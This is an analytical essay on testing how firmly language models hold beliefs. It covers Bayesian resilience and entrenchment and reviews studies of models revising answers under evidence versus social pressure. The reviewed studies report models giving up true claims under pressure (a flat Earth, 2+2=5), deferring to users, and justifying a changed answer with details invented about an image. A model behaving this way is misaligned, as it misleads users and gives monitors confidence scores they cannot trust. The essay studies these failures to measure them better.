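Two people can have the same credence in a claim and very different amounts of evidence for it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence its *weight*. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, he pointed out, but it always adds weight. (The statistician I. J. Good later used "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is a different quantity.)

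In the 1970s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms defined the resilience of a credence as 1 minus the largest amount it would move on learning any item, or any consistent combination of items, from a list of things one might learn. Resilience in this sense is always relative to the list. In 2005, the philosopher James Joyce argued that a larger body of evidence about some underlying chance tends to concentrate one's opinion about that chance, which makes the resulting credence more resilient.

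A standard example uses the beta distribution, which can describe uncertainty about a rate. Imagine a machine whose parts either pass or fail inspection, and take the claim that the next part will pass. If an observer's opinion about the pass rate is $\text{Beta}(a,b)$, their credence in the claim is $a/(a+b)$, and each new pass adds 1 to $a$ while each failure adds 1 to $b$. The two numbers therefore work roughly like counts of past passes and failures. Here is what five failures in a row do to two observers who both start at 0.95:

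| Starting opinion | Credence before | Credence after five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(19, 1) | 19/20 = 0.95 | 19/25 = 0.76 |
| Beta(1900, 100) | 1900/2000 = 0.95 | 1900/2005 ≈ 0.948 |

If the list contains only those five failures, Skyrms's measure gives the first observer a resilience of 0.81 and the second about 0.998.

A confidence score of 95% doesn't show which of these states a model is in. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that looks for surprising scientific hypotheses, tries to tell them apart by asking a model about a hypothesis many times and turning the answers into a beta distribution. The model may also reply that it cannot comment. If it often does, the system has fewer judgements to count and the distribution stays broad, so the system can tell ignorance from evenly balanced evidence. But asking 100 times instead of 10 also narrows the distribution, without giving the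 model any more evidence about the hypothesis. It therefore seems safer to measure resilience by supplying evidence and seeing how far the model's confidence moves.

### Where the resistance comes from

The two observers seem to show that equally confident people can respond differently to the same evidence. Bayes' rule allows this only if the likelihood ratios differ. The updated odds depend only on the starting odds and the likelihood ratio, so two claims with equal credence must move equally if the evidence has the same likelihood ratio for both. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* likewise includes the prior in the starting odds but not in the shift.

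In the machine example, the likelihood ratios differ. The first observer's odds fall from 19 to about 3.2, a ratio of 1/6, while the second's fall from 19 to about 18.1, a ratio of 0.95. Five failures give someone who has seen about twenty parts good reason to think that the machine is worse than it seemed, but someone who has seen two thousand can conclude that they are probably bad luck.

The second observer also assumes, perhaps without ever having considered it, that the machine is the same one as before. If an engineer replaced it last night, the two thousand old results are much weaker evidence about the next part, and the five failures should count heavily. Background assumptions typically affect resilience this way, by determining how strongly evidence bears on a claim.

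Assumptions about sources work similarly. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) considers an observer who has no record of past parts, only somebody's statement that the pass rate is 95%. If the observer thinks the statement has a 90% chance of being right, and has no idea of the rate if it is wrong, the credence that the next part will pass starts at 0.905. After 19 passes and one failure, the observer should be about 99% sure that the statement was right. If the first five parts all fail instead, the chance that it was right drops below one in 50,000, and the credence in a pass falls to 0.14.

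If a user instead tells a model to *assume* that the rate is 95%, the model should keep using 95% however many failures it sees. So a tester who sets the starting confidence in the prompt should give the model the past counts to test resilience, because telling it to assume a number mostly tests whether it follows instructions.

A tester can also look for the assumption behind a model's resistance to evidence. In the tax example, the model assumes that the 2024 tables still apply. Suppose it is 95% confident of a threshold, and a user shows it a government page with a higher figure. If the model assumes the year is 2024, it might treat the page as a proposal or a mistake. To check, the tester can supply the page alone, today's date alone, and both together. Say confidence falls to 90% with the page and to 80% with the date. Adding the two shifts in log-odds predicts 65% with both. If the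 actual result is 15%, the page had a much larger effect when the model also had the date. That would suggest that the resistance came from the assumed year rather than from an unusually firm belief about the threshold itself.

### Credences of 1 and entrenchment

Updating by Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditioning, cannot revise a credence of exactly 1. If $P(H)=1$, there is no probability left for cases in which $H$ is false, so for any evidence with a positive probability

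$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(E)}=1$$

Conditioning on $E$ also raises its probability to 1, and no later evidence can lower it. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more flexible rule, under which experience might raise $E$ only to 0.9. The new credence in $H$ is then $0.9\,P(H\mid E) + 0.1\,P(H\mid\text{not }E)$. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) describes another rule, by which an agent only partly commits to what it learns and ends up with a mixture of its old credence and the fully updated one. Both rules let an agent give partial weight to a doubtful document, but neither can lower a credence that is already 1, because the values being mixed are then all 1.

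A model that reports 100% confidence does not necessarily have a credence of 1. If it drops to 60% after reading a document, either its credence started below 1 or it doesn't update by conditioning. Shifts from 100% are awkward to measure because the log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the tester has to substitute a finite value. Researchers often measure shifts in *decibans*, where a shift of ten decibans multiplies or divides the odds by ten. A fall from 100% to 97% is a shift of about 15 decibans if the tester counts 100% as 0.999, but about 25 if the tester counts it as 0.9999.

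People sometimes give up things they were certain of, so a theory of revision needs more than conditioning. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of *belief revision* without probabilities. It describes a thinker by the set of claims they accept. When new information contradicts the set, the thinker faces Quine's problem of which claim to drop. Gärdenfors and Makinson later added an *entrenchment ordering*, which ranks claims by how reluctant the thinker is to give them up. If two claims together imply something the thinker must give up, the thinker drops the less entrenched claim, or both if they are equally entrenched.

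Suppose the model in the treaty example receives reliable information that governments signed the treaty 34 years ago, not 32. It must revise either the signing date, 1992, or its estimate of the current year, 2024. If the signing date is more entrenched, the model will revise the current year to 2026. If the current year is more entrenched, it will revise the signing date to 1990. A tester could work out part of a model's entrenchment ordering by setting up many such conflicts and recording which claim the model revises.

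Entrenchment differs from probability. The conjunction of ten independent, uncertain claims is less probable than any one of them, but it is as entrenched as the least entrenched of the ten. An entrenchment ordering also doesn't show how much evidence would overturn a claim, which a likelihood ratio helps to measure.

### Following one claim through the test

Kim, Kim and Thorne tested whether models respond to evidence in the right direction. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with no evidence, with a supporting passage, with a passage whose sentences they had replaced with conflicting ones, and with a passage that belonged to a different question. The models' average stated confidence was:

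| | No evidence | Supporting | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, science | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school maths | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, school maths | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Supporting passages raised confidence every time. Conflicting passages lowered it significantly only for GPT-4o. On science questions, irrelevant passages lowered confidence more than conflicting ones did, although an irrelevant passage has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so shouldn't change confidence at all. Passages from an entirely different subject had less effect.

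These figures are hard to interpret because they seem to measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave in each condition. With conflicting evidence, GPT-3.5's confidence in maths rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model had probably followed the mistaken working in the passage and become confident in the result. Its confidence in its original answers might well have collapsed, but an average of these scores wouldn't reveal it. A test of revisability has to measure confidence in the same claim before and after the evidence, even if the model changes its answer.

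The results also depended on how confidence was measured. Kim and colleagues compared evidence from a reputable source with evidence from an anonymous post, and made similar comparisons for detail, recency and experimental support. The stronger evidence led to higher stated confidence, but not reliably to higher token probabilities.

### Advice of known accuracy

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the same answer before and after it received evidence of a stated strength. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. A second prompt then described another language model's answer and gave that model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The other model was invented, so the researchers could choose its answers freely. It agreed with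 Gemma, disagreed, or gave no visible answer. The second prompt either showed Gemma's own first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers recorded the probability of Gemma's original answer both times, whichever answer it finally gave.

They used Bayes' rule to calculate how far Gemma's confidence should move, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. For example, a model with 80% confidence that receives opposing advice of 80% accuracy should fall to 50%, but a shift 2.58 times as large would take it to about 3%. In the same condition, supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence 1.095 times as far as it should have, which is close to ideal.

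That average is a slightly awkward measure because the ideal shift is zero when the adviser is only 50% accurate, which makes a ratio to it undefined. The confidence levels at which Gemma switched answers are a clearer measure. On a two-option question, one should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than one's own confidence. But with an adviser that was 70% accurate, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96%. This threshold was 92% when the adviser was 60% accurate, and still 77% when the adviser was 50% accurate and its advice was no better than a coin toss.

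The ideal calculation also assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. According to Gemma's prompt, the other model had learned from exactly the same dataset, which makes shared mistakes likely. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so agreement should raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.94. If they share many errors, they might both be right on 72% and both wrong on 12%, and agreement should raise confidence only to 0.86. Disagreement should lower confidence to 0.50 in both cases. So Gemma may have raised its confidence too much after agreement, but shared errors don't explain why it lowered its confidence too much after disagreement, at least when the two models are about equally accurate.

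Showing Gemma its own first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 and cut the rate at which opposing advice changed its answer from 85.0% to 39.2%. The earlier answer adds no evidence about a city's latitude, so this extra resistance is unjustified. After correcting for it, Kumaran and colleagues still found that opposing advice moved confidence twice as far as it should. If a tester leaves the first answer visible, the two errors can partly cancel, and the final score can look more reasonable than the updating that produced it.

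### News and human forecasters

Outside such experiments, nobody states how reliable a piece of evidence is. One substitute is to measure how much well-informed people change their forecasts when they see it. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question from the forecasting site Metaculus with news that appeared while the question was open. Six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, forecast each event before and after getting the news. The researchers compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the site's combined human forecast.

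The researchers conclude that models often move their forecasts in the right direction but not far enough. The claim about direction looks doubtful. The models' stated forecasts matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 22 to 35% of the time, while random guesses would match a third of the time. The best result rose to 49% when the researchers asked only whether the news should push the forecast up, down or neither, so some of the models may have interpreted the news better than their forecasts showed. When the models received all the earlier news as well as the latest item, the best result fell to 44%.

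The claim that models move too little is plausible for the larger ones, which tended to answer "no change" in the direct version of the task, but the smallest often predicted a rise when the crowd's forecast had fallen or stayed the same. The crowd is also a flawed standard. It had seen everything published since the question opened, while a model in the main test got the title and headline of one article. The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities so that 100% became about 0.73, while a model's score could reach 1. The study shows fairly well that these models didn't update as the crowd did, but it is weaker evidence that they failed to give one headline the weight it deserved.

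### Experimental results in biology

A third way to judge the size of a shift is to check how often the claims turn out to be true. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with hypotheses from three areas of biology, such as that a certain drug increases a certain gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. A real experiment had settled each hypothesis, but the models received only related results. For 256 hypotheses in each area, every model gave a probability with no results, then with one, and so on up to 16.

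If a model's shifts are the right size, a shift of ten decibans should go with a tenfold change in the odds that the hypothesis is true, compared with cases that started at the same confidence and hardly moved. The researchers summarised this with a slope, which is 1 for shifts of the right size and below 1 for shifts that are too large. Every model's slope was below 1. Qwen3-30B had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without written reasoning, so its shifts were about eight times too large. The same model had the highest slope, 0.89, after the researchers trained it with rewards for accurate probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell in between.

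This probably overstates how much models overreact when they generate their probabilities as text. Each probability was a single random sample, so some of the shifts were noise, which lowers the slope. But one version of the trained model calculated its probability directly, without sampling, and its slope was still only 0.41, so sampling noise can't explain its overreaction.

The slope also leaves out every case in which the probability did not change, which was 68% of all updates for the model with the slope of 0.89. Leaving the probability unchanged was often correct, since most results were inconclusive (in the drug data, 88% were). But the slope can't show whether the model also left it unchanged when a result should have moved it, which is what a tester looking for resistant claims would want to know.

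Large individual shifts can also add up to very little. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans towards the truth, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4, presumably because many of its shifts cancelled out. Comparing only its first and last scores would have suggested that it hardly responds to evidence.

Igoe and colleagues also tested whether the order of the evidence mattered by placing one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results and keeping the others the same. The order contained no information about the hypothesis, so the final probability should have been the same each time. Putting the strong result first raised Qwen3's log-odds by 0.69 decibans compared with the later positions, and lowered Claude Opus 5's by 0.27. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. The largest effect, in the version that calculates its probability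 directly, was 1.01 decibans, equivalent to the difference between 50% and about 56%. Effects of this size could matter to a tester looking for small shifts, and averaging over several orders is an easy remedy.

In another check, the researchers gave models a supporting result, a constructed opposite of it, and then both together. They compared the shift in confidence from both with the sum of the shifts from each alone. The average discrepancy was 7.54 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some discrepancy may be reasonable, because opposite results from the same experiment are also a reason to doubt the experiment.

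### When the score does not move

Suppose a model is 95% confident of a claim, reads what looks like strong evidence against it, and still reports 95%. The claim may be a background assumption, but there are several more ordinary explanations, and a tester can check most of them.

If a model's confidence doesn't move, the model may have ignored the evidence. DeepSeek 7B did about as well as the other models on the latitude questions of Kumaran and colleagues, but it didn't follow the advice. It's unlikely that it held firm beliefs about the latitudes of two thousand cities. A good control is to present the same kind of evidence against an unrelated claim that starts at the same confidence and should be open to revision. If confidence doesn't change for either claim, the problem is probably in how the model handles the evidence. The tester can also swap in supporting and irrelevant passages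 of the same length and check whether the score changes with the content.

A model might also ignore the evidence because it is copying its earlier answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even and, in one condition, replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model switched away from the answer it was shown 74.5% of the time when that answer was the wrong replacement and 8.8% of the time when it was the model's own, so it wasn't simply copying.

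Alternatively, the model may have read the evidence and judged it weak. To check, the tester can ask in a fresh conversation how likely such a document would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false, and then calculate the expected shift. It is better to ask for the two likelihoods separately, because *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for the log-likelihood ratio gave inflated values that often pointed in the wrong direction. If the model rates the document as strong but its confidence doesn't move, this explanation is wrong. If it rates the document as weak and its confidence hardly moves, its updating is consistent, and the tester can next examine why it rated it as weak.

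A third possibility is that the model accepted the evidence but didn't apply it to the claim. Suppose it reads an article dated June 2026 and still answers that governments signed the Maastricht Treaty 32 years ago. The tester can ask what year it is. If the model answers 2026, it took in the date but didn't use it in the subtraction. Adding the sentence "so the current year is 2026" to the original prompt supplies the missing step. If the answer changes to 34, the model could revise its assumption that the year was 2024 but hadn't inferred from the article that it should.

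When a model's stated confidence doesn't change after new evidence, the score may be failing to reflect a change in the model's credence. Models often repeat the same round number, and Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will keep an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The model's choice of answer is even less sensitive, since a model whose credence has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60 will usually still choose the same answer. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) addresses this by estimating separately how an agent accumulates evidence and how it turns the resulting belief into a choice. A simpler precaution is to check whether token probabilities and the results of repeated sampling also stay the same.

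Finally, the model may have seen the evidence in training. Its starting confidence may then already reflect it, and if so, Bayes' rule calls for no further shift. Invented evidence avoids this problem, as does evidence published after the model's training ended. Yuan and colleagues used only questions posted after October 2023 for this reason, but they didn't know exactly when their models' training had ended.

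If the model's confidence in a claim still doesn't change after all these checks, but its confidence in comparable claims does, the model is failing to update on evidence that it rates as strong. This is good reason to think the claim isn't revisable by this kind of evidence in this context. It doesn't show that the claim is a background assumption, because the model's confidence could be just as fixed for a minor fact that it never relies on for anything else. A claim that is easy to revise can also be a background assumption, like the year in the treaty example.

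Testers also need to check why a score moved. Gemma often abandoned its answer after receiving advice that was no better than chance, so when it followed good advice, it was probably reacting partly to being contradicted at all. A tester can estimate the effect of contradiction by including worthless advice as a control, then subtract that effect, in log-odds, from the effect of the real evidence.

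## Whether a claim survives pressure that contains no evidence

A tester should directly measure whether a model abandons an answer merely because somebody contradicted it, and correct for this if it does. *Pressure* is a challenge that supplies no evidence about the claim, such as repetition, an appeal to friendship or general scepticism. A model *capitulates* when it gives up or suspends a claim under pressure.

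### Combining the two tests

A well-held revisable claim should move when relevant evidence arrives and stay put under pressure. A hinge should stay put even when its holder can't answer the challenge. Moore replied to scepticism in roughly this spirit: he was surer that he had hands than he was of any premise a sceptic could use against it. Here is what the two tests can show together:

| Strong contrary evidence | Pressure | Likely explanation |
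|---|---|---|
| Claim moves | Claim stays | A well-held revisable claim |
| Claim moves | Claim gives way | The model follows whatever it last read, or defers to the user |
| Claim stays | Claim stays | A hinge, a dogmatic belief, or a model that ignores both messages |
| Claim stays | Claim gives way | The model responds to people more than to documents |

A background assumption could show any of these patterns, since neither test measures whether the model relies on the claim.

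In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on four small open models. If a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the researchers supplied a reference note supporting the right one. On average, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers after reading the note, and Qwen3 8B corrected 53.7%, so an evidence test alone would have made them look similar. But Llama gave up 70.5% of its right answers under pressure, while Qwen3 gave up only 17.1%.

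A pressure test alone can be just as misleading. The researchers trained Llama to keep its right answers when a user pushed back. On one set of fact-checking questions, it then gave in 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given good evidence.

Ma and colleagues measured capitulation on questions a model got right and updating on questions it got wrong, so their two rates never describe the same claim. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, apply both tests to one proposition, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. The model sees four versions of the case: one with new clinical evidence, one with a request from somebody who wants a particular answer, one with both and one with neither. If $p_E$, $p_P$, $p_{EP}$ and $p_0$ are the average probabilities it reports, the effect of pressure is

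$$\tfrac12\bigl[(p_P-p_0)+(p_{EP}-p_E)\bigr]$$

With values of 80% for evidence alone, 60% for pressure alone, 84% for both and 50% for neither, pressure adds 7 points on average and evidence adds 27. Extra text can change a model's response regardless of its content, so the versions without evidence include an uninformative remark that favors the same conclusion as the evidence, and the versions without pressure mention the same person but leave out the request.

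A model can have an average change of zero and still be unstable, since pressure might raise half of its answers by 20 points and lower the other half by 20. Guo and Cui therefore also record the size of each change regardless of direction. When they instructed models to resist pressure, some of the apparent improvement came from models moving in the opposite direction to the pressure. If a model becomes more confident because a user disagrees with it, the user's wishes are still affecting its answer. Guo and Cui also found that broad differences between models could change with the controls, the sampling settings or the answer format, so a single version of the test is a poor basis for ranking models by resistance.

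Pressure and evidence can overlap, because a user who says the answer is B might know something. The user's word is weak evidence about an obscure musician's occupation and could reasonably shift a doubtful answer a little. It is almost no evidence against 2 + 2 = 4, and repeating it adds nothing. The cleanest pressure tests therefore use claims so well established that a stranger's disagreement is no reason to reconsider them.

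### Five truisms under sustained challenge

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models into accepting that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They chose the corresponding truths because they are central as well as certain, though they consider the capital of Spain the least central of the five.

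The first test covered eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A repeat in February 2026 covered eight successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each dialogue opened with the false statement, which the model rejected. The user then made 20 different challenges, one per turn, with the earlier exchanges still in context.

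The four types of challenge contained no evidence about the particular claim. In relational challenges, the user asked the model to trust them as a friend or partner. In epistemic challenges, the user argued that the model only repeats its training data, cannot check that data and therefore doesn't know what it asserts. Other challenges exploited the model's concessions. For instance, when the model admitted that it wasn't certain, the user demanded that it apply the same doubt to the claim. In meta-argumentative challenges, the user criticised how the model was arguing, for example by accusing it of a predictable pattern of evasion.

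Sokol and colleagues counted a response as capitulation if the model endorsed the false statement or explicitly suspended judgement about the true one. Disclaiming certainty while still affirming the true statement did not count. They ran each dialogue five times in fresh conversations, and marked a turn as a capitulation if the model capitulated at that turn in any run.

All eight of the October models abandoned the claim under test, typically within three to eight turns, and relational challenges were enough to make them do so. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, agreed that Barcelona was the capital after the user appealed to friendship. Some of the February models rejected such appeals, even when the user threatened to end the conversation, but each of them also abandoned the claim at some point after the user turned to epistemic and meta-argumentative challenges. They tended to concede a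 general point first, such as that their confidence only reflects patterns in their training data. They then applied it to factual claims and finally abandoned the claim under test.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that models treat foundational claims the way people treat contested ones. The models defended a claim until they ran out of rebuttals, then withdrew it. On this view, a person would keep a core belief and reject the argument against it, even without being able to say what was wrong with the argument.

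### Whether the models lost an argument

This reading doesn't fit the October models very well. Even someone who thought the question was contested would want a reason to change their mind, and an appeal to friendship is not an argument about the capital of Spain. Deference to the user seems to explain those cases better.

It is more plausible that the February models were following the sceptical argument, but that argument supports suspending judgement at most. If a model can't rule out that its training data are wrong about the Earth's shape, that doesn't give it a reason to believe that the Earth is flat. Suspending judgement is consistent with accepting the argument, whereas a model that says 2 + 2 = 5 must be responding to something else. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that the two outcomes differ in significance, but their chart combines them, so it doesn't show how often the models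 merely followed the argument.

The chart also doesn't show how often models gave way at all, because one run in five is enough for a mark. Suppose a model capitulates in only one dialogue out of ten. With five claims and five independent runs of each, the chance that it gives way at least once is $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. "Every model gave way somewhere" is therefore compatible with a fairly low rate of capitulation. (The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike, so the true figure would be lower than 93%.)

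They reply that they only claim to have shown that such paths exist, and one failure proves that a claim isn't protected in every conversation. That is correct, but holding up in every conversation is a demanding standard for a core belief, especially as the researchers refined their prompts and added new lines of attack when the old ones failed. The result also leaves open whether the model would ever capitulate to an ordinary user who isn't trying to trap it.

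The procedure is also unclear. According to one passage, each run stopped as soon as the model capitulated, but according to the chart's caption, every dialogue continued for all 20 turns. Stopping early would hide any later reversal, and a model that accepts a flat Earth at turn 8 but affirms a round one at turn 9 has probably not changed its view very deeply.

The reading also needs a comparison with peripheral claims, which the experiment lacks. The same challenges could be repeated against a claim about the length of a minor river, in which the model starts out equally confident. If the model gave up the river's length after two turns and the Earth's shape after fifteen, the claim about the Earth's shape would be considerably more resistant, even though the model eventually gave it up. If it gave up both after the same number of turns, that would be much better evidence that it doesn't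 treat the foundational claim as special. Sokol and colleagues accept that their results leave open the possibility that foundational claims are more resistant than peripheral ones.

They tested no people either, but argue that two features of the data bear on the comparison with humans. The first is that, at the point of capitulation, no model kept the claim while conceding that it couldn't answer the argument. This is nearly true by definition, since a model that keeps the claim hasn't capitulated. In one of their own challenges, they criticise the model for admitting that it doesn't strictly know the claim while continuing to rely on it, which suggests that models do sometimes respond this way.

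The other feature is that the same approach got different models to give in across repeated runs, whereas the researchers expect more variation in how people give in. But the models all faced much the same sequence of challenges, and repeated runs at a temperature of zero should resemble each other. A human study using the same challenges could test the prediction properly.

### Playing along

A harder problem for any pressure test is that a model may play along without changing its view. Sokol and colleagues instructed the model not to accept the false statement merely as a hypothesis, and they didn't count responses that the model explicitly framed as hypothetical or accommodating. They accept that a model could still pretend without saying so. Models take on roles readily, so a model may treat a demand for sincere agreement as part of a role.

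A model's later answers are also ambiguous evidence of whether its view has changed. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a sun circling overhead like a lamp and ships that fade into the distance without dipping below a horizon. A real change of view should carry over to related questions in this way, but Sokol and colleagues point out that competent storytelling should too.

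Suppose a user badgers a model into agreeing that governments signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1990. The tester can then ask, in the same conversation, how many years later the euro was launched, which was in 1999. If the model answers 7, it is still using 1992 despite having agreed to 1990. An answer of 9 is some evidence of revision, because the model has used the false date in a calculation. For stronger evidence, the tester can set a task in which a mistake would affect someone outside the conversation, such as checking the dates on a museum label before it is printed.

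A second conversation would help, in which the user openly invites the model to pretend that the date was 1990 and then sets the same tasks. If the model corrects the museum label to 1992 after the invitation but changes it to 1990 after the badgering, pretence is a poor explanation for the change. If it does the same thing in both conversations, the test doesn't show whether the model was pretending after the badgering.

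If the model returns to 1992 in a new conversation, that doesn't show whether it was pretending, because the prompt never changed the weights and the model should return to 1992 either way. A return to 1992 within the same conversation doesn't prove that it was pretending either, because it could have revised its view and then revised it back. On the behavioural definition of credence, a model that acts on 1990 in every task we can set has changed its credence for the length of that conversation, even if something inside the model still registers 1992.

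### Stated confidence as a warning sign

Falling confidence might warn users that a model is about to give up a right answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tracked the confidence of six models over several turns of persuasion. The models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. A user then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers asked the question again separately and left that answer out of the conversation so that it couldn't influence later turns. This method can detect a change in a model's answer even when the model rejects the user's argument in conversation, though the model could still be going along with the user when it answers separately.

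The researchers defined robustness as the percentage of questions on which the model did not go from a right answer to a wrong one within four messages. They then repeated the experiment, asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 5 with each answer. Asking for confidence lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, although research on people had suggested that expressing an attitude strengthens it. GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 percentage points on average, but Mistral 7B gained 36.3 points on the general questions when no extra persuasion tactics were used.

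Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence level as a number may bring out hidden doubts, or that the extra task may interfere with keeping the answer. They also suggest that the number may have little connection to any stable internal state. They did not test these explanations. Whatever the cause, a confidence question can change the behaviour it is supposed to monitor, so a tester should run the pressure test both with and without it.

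The experiment also mixes pressure with apparent evidence. In one of the four types of appeal, the user only repeats the false claim. In the others, the user may cite facts or expert bodies that GPT-4o invented to sound convincing. A model that accepts a fabricated report from a genetics institute is making a mistake, but it isn't capitulating in the sense used here. The robustness scores average over all four types.

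Huang and colleagues report that confidence declines progressively before an answer changes and may therefore work as an early warning. Their own figures support this for only some of the models. The table compares answers that changed after the fourth message with answers that never changed. It gives mean confidence at the start and after the third message, when the answers in both groups were still right:

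| Model | Changed after the fourth message | Never changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.34 → 3.90 | 4.56 → 4.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.55 → 3.90 | 4.55 → 4.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.61 → 4.41 | 4.63 → 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.98 → 4.42 | 4.91 → 4.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.96 → 4.13 | 3.96 → 3.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.59 → 4.04 | 2.85 → 3.12 |

In the first three models, confidence fell further in the answers that were about to change. In Mistral 7B it fell by about half a point whether or not the answer was about to change, so the fall was of little use for predicting changes. In the last two models it rose just before the answers changed. These groups are small, with 20 to 124 changed answers per model. More importantly, 61.8% of all the changes came right after the first message, before a monitor could observe any trend.

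In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) found stated confidence even less useful. They gave ten commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, questions about computer-generated images. The program that drew each image also calculated the answer, so the researchers knew exactly when a model had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

In one experiment, a user either asserted a wrong answer, with or without a reason, or expressed doubt. The researchers measured how often each model then gave up a right answer, and subtracted how often it did so when the user simply asked for its final answer. The difference ranged from 6.2 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 72.8 for Thinking Machines' Inkling. Before this subtraction, Grok 4.6 gave up 2.3% of its right answers to questions it could settle by looking at the image, such as how many blocks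 were in a stack, but 26.4% when it had to work out what would follow from a change to the scene. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 70% of its right answers to both kinds of question, even though it could check the first kind directly against the image.

A second experiment tested how repeated assertion affects confidence. Three invented peers always contradicted the model, all giving the same answer and the same justification. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 66.3% of its right answers, compared with 5.0% when the user only asked for a final answer. Yet its mean stated confidence across all questions in this condition rose from 0.917 to 0.951. No model's mean confidence moved by more than 0.050 in this condition. The largest movement in any condition was 0.079, for Claude Sonnet 5 when it saw real answers from other models.

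The models' credences may have changed much more than their reported confidence did. As in the study by Kim and colleagues, the second score belongs to whatever answer the model gives second, so a model that goes from 95% confidence in A to 95% in a conflicting answer B has an implied confidence in A of at most 5%. The averages also combine cases where peers talked a model out of a right answer with cases where they corrected a wrong one, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Still, a user who looks only at the reported confidence gets almost no sign that anything has changed. In one example, a model that kept the right answer and a model that abandoned it both reported 0.99 before and after. The one that abandoned it justified its new answer by describing three holes that weren't in the image.

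Huang and colleagues recommend confidence as an early indicator, but Jawaid and colleagues conclude that it doesn't flag a revision. Their measurements are compatible, because Huang and colleagues looked at the turns before an answer changed, while Jawaid and colleagues compared scores before and after a single challenge. A direct comparison would require knowing whether the image models started with lower confidence in the right answers they gave up than in those they kept, which mean scores can't show.

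If a model gives in to pressure, its confidence in the original claim should fall sharply, so asking about that claim again would reveal the change. But the drop may come too late to serve as a warning, and confidence can even rise under opposition. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) placed models in four-member discussions of moral questions and varied how many of the other members disagreed. The more capable models were most confident in their initial position when only some of the other members disagreed. When all of them disagreed, these models still conformed 41.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the less capable models. A monitor that relies on falling confidence could miss some cases of conformity, because partial opposition can make a model look more secure than it is.

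## How much else depends on a claim

Sokol and colleagues chose their five truths partly because so much human knowledge depends on them. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the models' other answers depend on them too. Finding out requires measuring centrality in the model itself. A tester can make the model give up a claim and check which of its other answers change, or put two claims in conflict and see which one the model gives up.

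### Changing one claim and checking the others

Suppose a model assumes that the year is 2024, and a tester tells it that the year is 2026. Its answer to "How old is someone born in 1990?" should change, but the date it gives for the Maastricht Treaty should not. The tester then asks 20 questions that depend on the year and 20 that don't. If 18 of the year-dependent answers change and only one of the others does, the model's answers depend on the year much as they should. If ten answers change in each group, the new information has probably just disrupted the model's answers, whether or not they depend on the year.

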